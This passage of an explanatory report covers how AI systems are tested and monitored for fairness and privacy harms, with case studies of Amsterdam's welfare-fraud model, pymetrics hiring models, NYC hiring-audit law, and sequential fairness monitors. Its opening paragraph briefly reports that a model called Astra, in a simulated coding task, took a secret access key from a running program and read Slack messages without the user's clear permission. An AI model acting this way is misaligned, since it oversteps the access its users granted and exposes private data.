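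The simulation of staff coding sessions is more relevant to privacy, because its definition of serious misbehavior includes uploading personal data to unapproved services. In one simulated task, Astra took a secret access key from a running program and used it to read Slack messages, without clear permission from the user. But OpenAI counted only 34 serious flags of all kinds for Astra, too few for a useful forecast of privacy failures alone, and the coding tasks of OpenAI staff are unlike most people's use of a chatbot.

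OpenAI says the technique could simulate any property of a model in use. Testing for some privacy failures would mainly require a new grader, such as one that counts replies that give out a private person's address or reveal a health condition to someone who should not know about it. However, OpenAI automatically removes identifying information from conversations before replaying them. If a user asked where a named person lives, the tester would have to put an invented name into the request, and the model could not have memorized an address for someone who does not exist.

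The sample also leaves out many of the most sensitive conversations. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT's temporary chats, business accounts and, for technical reasons, every conversation with an attached file. People probably share most medical letters and résumés with a chatbot as attachments, so the current simulation would miss much of the use that matters for privacy and hiring.

Fairness forecasts would also need group labels and many more conversations. Suppose hateful replies occur 39 times per 100,000 conversations with one group of users and twice as often with another. By the sample-size formula given earlier, the developer would need about 60,000 conversations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the second group made up only 2% of users, the developer could estimate the first group's rate almost exactly from a random sample, and would need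 only about 40,000 conversations from the second group. But a random sample would have to include about 2 million conversations to contain those 40,000, which is more than the study used for all four models. To detect a 20% difference in rates rather than a doubling, the developer would need about 1.1 million conversations from each group.

A chatbot's developer often doesn't know a user's ethnicity or religion. The developer could use a model to infer them from the conversations, but that would create the kind of records that a privacy test is supposed to protect. Asking volunteers to state their group would be less intrusive, although the volunteers might differ from other users. For traits that a name can signal, the developer could replay each conversation under several invented names and compare the replies. This would combine realistic requests with the precision of a matched-pair test.

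Some unfairness only becomes visible later. Graders can identify an abusive reply immediately, but they can't determine whether an applicant the model advised against hiring would have done the job well. To forecast false positive rates, a developer would have to link old requests to what later happened to the people in them, perhaps after a year. Even then, the employer would know the outcome only for the applicants it hired.

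Finally, the developer needs the right to use the conversations. OpenAI says it analyzed only chats from users who let it use their data. A hospital or an employer would have to establish its own right to reuse patients' or applicants' messages, which often contain facts about relatives or colleagues who never agreed to that use. The people who refuse permission may be those whom a leak would harm most, so a forecast that leaves them out could underestimate the harm.

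## What records of deployed systems showed that earlier tests had missed

OpenAI could check its forecasts because it counted the same failures before and after release. Organizations that use AI to score welfare applicants, job seekers or patients have rarely published such a comparison. But in a few cases outsiders obtained enough records to see how a deployed system treated people, and they found harms that earlier tests had missed or could not have detected.

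### Amsterdam's welfare check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of real errors.

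Smart Check scored each application using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and past benefits, and flagged it if the score was above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can indicate a person's likely ethnicity.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so the city was treating its employees' conclusions as the truth. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains how the investigative news organization analyzed the model, describes two weaknesses in this data. The city admitted that labeling a case "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective, so the model could learn any prejudice in the old labels. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas the city's ordinary process flagged about 7% of people on welfare.

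The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups, so it compared each group's false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. The more familiar false positive rate divides by only those who did not need investigating. Lighthouse Reports gives the false positive share and three other measures for the first version of the model.

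| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged at 1.3 times the Dutch rate by the city's measure, but at 1.7 times by the false positive rate. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled "investigation-worthy", which explains the difference. A group with more such labels has fewer people whom the model can wrongly flag, and this lowers the group's result on the city's measure. If some of the labels were unfair, the city would also have counted some wrongful flags as correct, and no error rate calculated from those labels could reveal this.

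Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organizations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

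### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, which makes some examples count for more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula for the weight of an example:

weight = (share of examples in its group × share with its label) / share with both

Suppose 40% of the training cases concern people with a non-Western nationality, and half of all cases are labeled "investigation-worthy". If nationality and label were unrelated, 20% of cases would combine the two. If 25% actually do, each of those cases gets a weight of 20/25, or 0.8. Western cases with the same label make up 25% of all cases instead of the expected 30%, so each gets a weight of 30/25, or 1.2. In the reweighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label.

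The city changed its weights in the same directions, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city told the public that, on almost all sensitive characteristics, the model treated groups more equally than its existing process did.

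Lighthouse Reports later found that the correction had widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked how the model treated parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women.

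### The pilot and its competing explanations

In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. This reversed the first version's pattern and matched the caseworkers' pattern. The model also led to more investigations than before, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. In November 2023, the official in charge of social affairs stopped the project.

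Accounts of the pilot disagree. An account of the project on Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. The journalists' accounts differ on whether a comparison was possible. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports' methodology says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If so, any comparison with caseworkers has to rely on figures from before the pilot.

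The extra investigations are the easiest result to explain. More than half of the cases in the model's training data were worth investigating, but far fewer of the applicants it later scored were. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging applicants was too low and that raising it would have fixed this problem. But a low threshold doesn't explain why the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

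Chance could explain part of the gap between men and women, depending on the underlying rates. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap at least that large would appear about 16% of the time even if the true rates were equal. If it wrongly flagged 20% and 24.4%, a gap at least as large as that one would appear only about 3% of the time.

Reweighting may have contributed to the reversal by nationality. In thousands of simulated datasets, Ionescu and colleagues found that it narrowed gaps partly by making results worse for one group. When a minority had a higher rate of a medical condition, reweighting made the model miss an additional 6% of that group's cases. This accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness, while overall accuracy hardly changed. In a welfare check, people are harmed by being flagged rather than missed, so reweighting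 would probably harm the group with the lower recorded rate, which in Amsterdam was Dutch applicants. However, the reweighted model had seemed to treat the groups equally on the earlier applications, so reweighting alone cannot explain the pilot's results.

The applicants may have changed, because those in the earlier test had applied at least a year before. The earlier test may also have overstated how well reweighting worked. The city discovered the bias in those applications, and if it used the same ones to test the correction, the result was not independent evidence, because a correction chosen to suit one set of applicants will usually work less well on the next.

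People involved in the project drew different conclusions. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing and refinement. De Zwart thought the city should not use past behavior to judge applicants at all. The Participation Council, an advisory group that included welfare recipients, had called in March 2022 for an end to the project. It argued that analyzing every applicant's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that no bias test could address.

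European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to the organization's knowledge. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, but they could not check. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its figures for the reweighted model differed from its own published report by more than rounding error. The totals covered one characteristic at a time, so the journalists could not tell from them whether De Zwart was right about migrant women.

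The pilot worked as a test because it revealed the problem after about 1,600 applications and kept the city from using the model on everyone. But the people wrongly flagged during the pilot suffered the consequences. The city also went back to screening by caseworkers, which it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### Hiring models that passed when pooled

Pymetrics, which screened job applicants through online games, also tried to remove bias from its models before employers used them. In a study it funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The company analyzed results from real applicants and found no difference between groups large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines.

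In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues reanalyzed the company's records under an agreement that gave the company no veto over their research. The data covered 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each model, an employer supplied at least 50 current employees, and the model learned to distinguish their playing style from that of random people in the company's database. On average, the models did not recommend about 42% of applications, and employers were likely to reject these without reading them.

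The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants across all positions combined, an impact ratio of 0.90, well above the 0.8 guideline. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact on them. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Adverse impact on Asian applicants appeared in 5.3% of the positions analyzed, which received about 15% of all applications from Asian applicants.

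Pooling can hide such gaps because a model that favors a group can cancel out one that disfavors it, as in this invented example.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Position 2 | 700 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 1 |
| Both positions | 1,100 of 2,000 | 1,200 of 2,000 | 0.92 |

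A Black applicant whom the first model rejects gains nothing from the second model's results at another company. Pooling can also hide a gap if Black applicants apply more often to positions where the model recommends nearly everyone. The US guidelines in force at the time applied to each job separately for this kind of reason. Even grouping positions by broad occupation, such as sales or law, would have hidden the gaps in every field except architecture and engineering.

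*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited five years of records from Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff used a commercial search tool to draw up shortlists for employers. Overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but women's impact ratio was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries, and the ratio for women aged 46 to 55 was 0.77. The records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although this age group made up 15.6% of the city's labor force, and an impact ratio cannot detect the exclusion of people who are not in the data.

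Testing hundreds of positions also risks false alarms. Before correction, 136 of the 772 positions (17.6%) appeared to have adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues reduced this to 82 with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which should keep false alarms to about four of the 82 on average. The share fell more steeply for Hispanic applicants, from 6.1% to 0.8%. A few extra false alarms may remain because each test used the racial group with the highest selection rate as the comparison, and in a small sample that rate may be high partly by luck.

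About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the harm, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They probably did undercount the people affected, but the 10.6% figure could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race fared differently from those who didn't.

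Testing one model at a time would also have missed a harm that arises across employers, the repeated rejection of the same applicants. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each decision independently had a 42% chance of going against the applicant, the figure would be about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and still found more repeated rejections than independent decisions would produce.

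The likely cause is that many of the decisions relied on the same information. The company reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and some employers shared a model, so an applicant whose playing style suited few models could get the same answer repeatedly. To see whether applying elsewhere would help, the researchers had the company score 939 past applicants with 495 models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But under a more realistic pattern of applications, applicants needed to apply to 25 positions to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, rather than the 10 they would need if decisions were independent.

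Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so some of the repeated rejections may have been justified. This doesn't affect the finding of adverse impact, which is based on who gets through, regardless of the reason.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong outcome

Smart Check and the hiring models also had questionable targets. Smart Check predicted which applications city employees would consider worth investigating, and the hiring models predicted who resembled an employer's current staff. Those are not the same as applications with real errors or people who would be good workers. A model with the wrong target can pass every test of its predictions and still do harm.

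The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for additional care, which Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) explain in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost rather than how much care the patient needed. Health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

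Suppose the algorithm predicts that two patients will each cost $6,000 next year. The white patient has two chronic illnesses, while the Black patient has four but has had less treatment for them. If both do cost $6,000, the predictions were correct, and the algorithm treated two people with the same predicted cost equally. A test that compared predicted with actual costs by race would show nothing wrong, however many patients it included, because the test data has the same flaw as the algorithm.

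The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with patients' health. Ragnedda and Ruiu report that using a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that these results came from one algorithm at one academic medical center and may not apply elsewhere. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate.

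A wrong target can also mislead someone trying to make a model fairer. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors may record less often in minority patients because they screen fewer of them. If a minority group has a higher rate and the records are accurate, reweighting will make the model miss more of that group's cases. If the records undercount the group's cases so badly that its rate looks low, reweighting may partly correct the error. The training data alone cannot show which is true. A developer could find out by screening a sample of patients from every group, regardless of what their doctors had recorded.

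Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to identify who chose a system's target, what alternatives they considered and why the target is a good substitute for the real goal. Such an audit would have forced someone to justify using spending as a measure of sickness, though it would not have guaranteed a better choice.

### New York City's mandatory hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check those tools every year for differences by sex and race. Employers must post a summary of the results, but the law does not require any particular impact ratio.

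Few employers have posted audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing the Audits* that an early search, *Null Compliance* (2024), found 13 distinct audit reports. They continued to search until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organizations. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had audits they could find, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law.

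The audits measure little of what an applicant would want to know. They don't have to cover age or disability. If a tool scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top few. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews the top 100 applicants, and 80 of them are men, the ratio for women at the interview stage is 0.25. Before enforcement began, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) warned in *Local Law 144* that the median measure could not reliably detect bias. They worked for Holistic AI, a company that later carried out some of the audits.

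Auditors may also combine data from several employers and jobs, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The pymetrics results show how much combining data can hide. The law allows test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports used test data. One of those audits used randomly generated scores, and another used data that gave every group the same selection rate.

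Even so, 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Each audit reports many ratios and some groups were small, so this doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. The ratios were also not always reliable, since 54% of the audits reported at least one above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition.

Missing data made the results even less certain, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone whose group was unknown belonged to one group. Suppose a tool selects 450 of 1,000 women and 50% of men, so the ratio for women is 0.9, and another 500 applicants did not state their sex. If all 500 were women whom the tool rejected, it would have selected 450 of 1,500 women, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. By this method, 70% of the reported ratios could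 have been below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, and when the researchers instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

The city has enforced the law weakly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the first two years of enforcement. The city agency responsible had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Both checks covered only companies that had posted an audit, so they could not show how many others should have.

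The agency relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. One test caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Even with a better hotline, complaints seem a poor way to detect this kind of bias, because a rejected applicant cannot see how a tool treated other applicants.

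Timko and Schmidt, whose firm also performs these audits, report that the agency saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. The agency fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better reviews of posted audits. But it declined to look for violations beyond those people complain about, or to fully investigate the potential problems the Comptroller had found.

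### Causes and success rates that observation cannot show

Records of a system in use can show a difference between groups without revealing its cause. The search tool, the staff who chose the search terms, and the data on candidates could each have contributed to the gaps in Barcelona. The vendor did not disclose how its tool ranked people, and staff kept no record of why they chose one candidate over another. For the hiring models, Bommasani and colleagues could not determine whether a less discriminatory model would have met the employers' needs equally well.

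It is also hard to tell whether people would have done better without the software. Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to large US employers and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That is close to their own figure of 10.6%, but the two studies measured different things in different jobs, so they don't show which method of screening is fairer. Amsterdam could have made a better comparison by randomly assigning some applications to the model and others to caseworkers during the same months.

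Some errors never enter the records, such as the rejection of someone who would have done the job well. In Amsterdam, welfare applications that Smart Check did not flag went through ordinary processing, where staff could still refer them to investigators but usually had no reason to. It is therefore uncertain how many errors in these applications the model missed.

These cases also cannot show what share of deployed systems work well. Journalists and researchers are more likely to investigate a system they suspect of causing harm, and to publish what they find if they are right. The best-documented failures also come from organizations that were unusually willing to let outsiders look, such as Amsterdam, which released its code at once, and pymetrics, which shared its data voluntarily. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable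 groups too often, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias, so neither could have known whether its system was fair.

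## Monitoring after release

Rotterdam and the French agency could have found out by monitoring their models after release. Monitoring can also reveal harms that no earlier test could have caught, because the people a model scores, the world around them and the product change. But monitoring is slow for small groups, and some of the outcomes it needs are never observed.

### From log entry to withdrawal

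Suppose the employer from the first section now uses its hiring tool, which rejects everyone it predicts will quit within a year. For each applicant, the employer logs the input data, the risk score, the tool's version, the threshold and whether a manager overrode the result. It stores the applicant's group in a separate file that few people can open, and adds the outcome once it is known.

The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. Six months would be too short here, because the employer needs a year to learn whether someone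 stayed.

The employer then recomputes its measures on a schedule. It can calculate selection rates and impact ratios every week, but it has to wait for outcomes before calculating error rates. It should calculate each measure for every group in the original test and for each job separately, since gaps in individual positions at pymetrics did not show up in pooled figures.

The employer should write down its thresholds for action before launch, when nobody has a result to defend. For example, an analyst might investigate if an impact ratio drops below 0.85, and the employer might suspend the tool for that job on strong evidence that the ratio is below 0.8. Complaints can also point to problems. *Statement 38*, part of the Australian government's standard for public agencies, requires agencies to monitor for unintended consequences. Such monitoring typically includes giving people ways to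 contest results and checking whether some groups are not using the system at all.

Someone also needs the authority to act on the monitoring results. *Statement 38* requires agencies to make sure operators understand when, why and how to intervene, and the AI Act will require that the people overseeing a high-risk system can override its output or stop it. An employer should probably give this authority to someone whose targets don't depend on the tool.

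| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A data feed broke or someone set the wrong threshold | Fix it and review the affected decisions |
| Applicants' records no longer predict who will quit | Retrain the model and validate it again |
| The harm is limited to one job or group | Restrict the tool and let people make those decisions |
| The harm is serious and nobody can explain or fix it | Withdraw the tool |

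The same Australian standard, in *Statement 23*, asks agencies to build in bias thresholds they can adjust after deployment. An agency can change a threshold in a day, while retraining may take months.

Retraining can also make a problem permanent. If the tool has wrongly learned that applicants from one district quit early, it rejects them all, and the employer collects no new evidence that could correct the error. The AI Act calls this a feedback loop, and will require developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible.

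### Changes in applicants, outcomes and the product

If the employer starts advertising at colleges, the tool will score more young people with short work histories. It may flag more applicants even though the model has not changed. The employer can detect this kind of shift in applicants within days by comparing the new applicants' data with the test set.

A change in how people behave is harder to see. If wages rise, for example, the share of flagged applicants who would quit might fall from 60% to 40%. The false discovery rate would then rise from 40% to 60%, but the change would be visible only in outcomes, because the applicants' data, the risk scores and the selection rates would all look the same.

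The product can change too, for example when the vendor updates the model or the employer rewrites its application form. The log records when the product changed, but the mix of applicants may have changed in the same month. To separate the two causes, the employer can run the old and new versions of the model on the same people. Suppose the impact ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.78 in the month of an update. If the old version gives 0.89 on that month's applicants, the update caused nearly all of the fall. If it gives 0.79, nearly all of the fall came from the change in applicants. The employer can only make this comparison if the vendor keeps the old version available.

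### How long a gap takes to detect

By the sample-size formula given earlier, a test needs about 680 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false positive rates of 10% and 15%. If the smaller group yields five usable outcomes a day, collecting that many takes 136 days. In that time, the tool wrongly flags about 102 members of the group, 34 more than it would at the lower rate.

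For the hiring tool, the first outcomes arrive only after a year, so the employer would have its answer 501 days after launch. By then, the tool would have wrongly flagged about 375 of the roughly 2,500 applicants from the group who would have stayed, 125 more than at the lower rate.

The employer has to follow everyone hired in a given period for a full year before it can measure how often the model's flags are correct. After three months, it knows who has quit, but it can't yet count anyone as having stayed for the year. If it used only those early outcomes, all of them would be departures, so every flag among them would look correct.

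Selection rates are much faster to check because measuring them doesn't require outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes. About 80 people per group are enough to detect a difference between selection rates of 80% and 60%. If seven members of the smaller group apply each day, the employer could detect this difference in less than two weeks. But a gap in selection rates doesn't show how many rejections were mistakes.

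### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

An employer that has to wait 136 days will want to look at the results earlier. If the tool is fair and the employer tests for a gap at the 5% level at regular intervals, each time using all the data so far, every test is another chance to mistake a random fluctuation for a real gap.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
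| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

The chance after five looks would be 23% if each used entirely new data. It is lower here because the looks share most of their data, but it keeps rising towards 100% if the employer never stops looking. If the employer decides on five looks in advance, it can correct for this by using a significance level of about 1.6% at each look.

A sequential test lets the employer look as often as it likes. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one in which an imaginary gambler bets that the model is unfair. To check false positive rates, the auditor pairs people who would have stayed, one from each group. The gambler starts with $1, and after each pair her money changes as follows:

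new amount = old amount × [1 + λ(b − a)]

Here b is 1 if the tool wrongly flagged the person from group B and 0 otherwise, and a is the same for group A. The stake λ is the share of her money she bets, and she must choose it before seeing the result. If λ is 0.2, her money grows by 20% when the tool wrongly flags only the person from group B and shrinks by 20% when it wrongly flags only the person from group A. Otherwise it stays the same.

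If the two rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely, so on average the auditor makes nothing. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of her money ever reaching $20 to one in 20. She can therefore check after every pair, declare the tool unfair if she reaches $20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole audit.

If the rates are 15% and 10%, the tool flags only the person from group B in 13.5% of pairs and only the person from group A in 8.5%. The gambler's money then typically grows by just under 0.6% per pair, and she reaches $20 after about 530 pairs on average, or 106 days at five pairs a day. This assumes she bets in the right direction with a nearly ideal stake. Chugg and colleagues' method starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it based on earlier results, so it would usually take longer.

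A tool that becomes unfair later is harder to catch. With a fixed stake of 0.2, the gambler would typically have about 3 cents left after 1,000 pairs from a fair tool, and would then need about 1,180 unfair pairs to reach $20. Adjusting the stake reduces these losses. Chugg and colleagues report that their method still worked when they retrained the model during the audit.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that update their estimate of a system's bias, with a margin of error, after every decision. Some of the margins hold for all the estimates at once, while narrower ones hold only for the estimate at a single time. An employer that reacts to whichever estimate looks worst needs the wider margins.

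Many commercial monitors check each period separately. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites Amazon SageMaker Clarify, which recalculates bias measures on each new batch of data and sends an alert if the confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. A small but persistent gap may never trigger one. The paper instead uses a CUSUM (cumulative sum) monitor, which adds up small excesses over time. Suppose the employer tolerates a gap of 2 points and the actual gap is 4. A monitor that sends an alert only when the gap reaches 8 points in a single month might miss this for years, but a CUSUM monitor adds the 2 excess points each month and, if its limit is 10, raises an alarm after five months.

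### Outcomes that never arrive

The vendor tested the tool on past employees, but once the employer uses it to reject applicants, nobody learns whether those applicants would have stayed. This is the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whose outcomes are observed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most.

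Suppose the first 1,000 applicants from each group have the same results as in the vendor's test, and the employer hires everyone the tool doesn't flag. In group B, 540 of those hired stay for a year, and the employer rejects the 400 people the tool flags. If all 400 would have quit, the false positive rate is zero. If all of them would have stayed, it is 400/940, or 43%. For group A, the same calculation gives a range of zero to 22%. Because these ranges overlap, the employer can't tell from its records which group has the higher false positive rate.

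One option is to predict the missing outcomes with another model, an approach that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* studies. It depends on how accurate the predictions are for people whose outcomes nobody has seen. If flagged applicants differ from hired ones in ways the data doesn't record, the predictions will be wrong, and nobody will be able to tell from the records.

A more reliable way is to hire a few flagged applicants at random. If the employer hires one in ten, it takes on 40 from group B and 20 from group A. Suppose 16 from group B and 8 from group A stay, and the other 36 quit within a year. A 95% interval for the false positive rate then runs from about 16% to 29% in group B and from 6% to 15% in group A, which is enough to show that group B fares worse. Losing 36 new employees seems acceptable for an employer, but a hospital could not randomly withhold treatment to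 test a model.

### Guessed groups and people who cannot complain

Many organizations don't know their applicants' ethnicity, so they estimate it from names or addresses. Random mistakes in these estimates usually make a gap between groups look smaller, but mistakes related to the decision can make it look larger. Suppose half of a minority lives in districts where most people belong to it, and a hiring tool has a false positive rate of 20% for that half and 10% for the other, or 15% overall. An employer that guesses ethnicity from addresses may identify only the first half and report 20%. If people then move between districts, the measured gap could change even though the tool still treats them the same way.

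Complaints could reveal harms that the figures miss, but only if people know they have been affected. A woman who is never shown a job advertisement won't know to complain about it. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm delivered job advertisements in a discriminatory way, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October. Napolitano (2026) explains in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* that both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found a striking gender gap in who saw the advertisements.

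### Does monitoring catch unfairness in practice?

There seems to be little public evidence of organizations catching unfairness through their own routine monitoring, even in health care and lending, where records are extensive. One reason may be a lack of tools. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* points out that none of the seven monitoring tests in an influential 2017 checklist for machine learning products covers fairness. Two widely used open-source fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, evaluate a model at a single point in time.

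Chugg and colleagues tested their method on data about credit defaults, insurance and the US census. Their results show that a lender could use such a method to detect a gap, but not that any lender has done so.

Amsterdam's pilot is the clearest success described so far. The city had planned to measure bias, and someone had the power to stop the project. The pooled analysis at pymetrics missed the gaps, and in the Facebook case, outsiders discovered the gap. These few cases suggest that monitoring depends heavily on choosing the right level of detail and works better when outsiders can check the results.

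### Privacy risks that grow after release

Unlike its fairness, a fixed model's privacy can decline even while its users, its use and the world stay the same, because attackers improve. Suppose a model's training data includes 100,000 patients, and the best attack at release identifies 1% of them at a very low false positive rate. If a researcher then publishes an attack that identifies 5% at the same false positive rate, the number of exposed patients rises from 1,000 to 5,000. Developers should therefore repeat their privacy tests on old models whenever a better attack appears.

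Data published after a model's release can make its outputs identifiable. For example, a hospital's model might reproduce a letter, without a name, about a firefighter who lost two fingers in a warehouse fire. The letter might identify nobody until a local newspaper puts its archive online, including a story about the fire. Differential privacy limits this risk for people in the training data, but not the risk that someone will use a model to infer facts about a person from newly published pages.

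When a new attack appears, the developer of a hosted model can block certain requests, limit the number of attempts or replace the model. If the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, anyone may already have a copy. The AI Act distinguishes between withdrawal, which stops further supply, and recall, which aims to get a system back or disable it. A developer can withdraw released weights from its own website but cannot practically recall every copy. It should therefore have stronger evidence that the model protects privacy before releasing the weights than before offering the same model as a service.

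### Logs as a privacy risk

The logs used for monitoring contain private information. An applicant might tell a recruiting chatbot that a gap in her career was due to cancer treatment, and a thief or a curious employee could find that in the log. Longer storage increases the risk, but the employer can't check outcomes after a year if it deletes everything after a month. It can compromise by deleting the conversation early and keeping only the score, the decision and the applicant's demographic group.

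*Statement 38* calls for agencies to monitor what people type and what the system answers for disclosures of sensitive information. Its security measures also include limiting human review to authorized people and ensuring that the data can be deleted completely.

A developer can reduce the need for human review by having a model read the conversations and report only overall patterns, as OpenAI did in its study of users' names. It can also suppress any result based on fewer than, for example, 1,000 people, so that no result describes an individual. But this minimum would hide a failure that affected every user who writes in a rare language, if there were only 300 of them. Staff who see only overall patterns also can't warn a person whose address the model gave out.

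Differential privacy sets a more precise limit by adding random noise to the totals. If ε is 0.1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to each count. That hardly matters for a count of 100,000. But among the 680 people in the smaller group, the tool wrongly flags about 102, and that number already varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 9. The added noise nearly doubles the uncertainty, so privacy protection makes unfairness hardest to detect in small groups.

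Repeated reports also weaken the guarantee. If a developer publishes a new total every week and each total covers everyone so far, the limits on ε add up to 5.2 after a year. One person's data could then change the probability of a given set of results by a factor of up to about 180, compared with 1.1 for a single report.

### Sensitive data for bias testing in the EU

European organizations have often been unsure whether they may collect data on ethnicity, health or religion to test for bias. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

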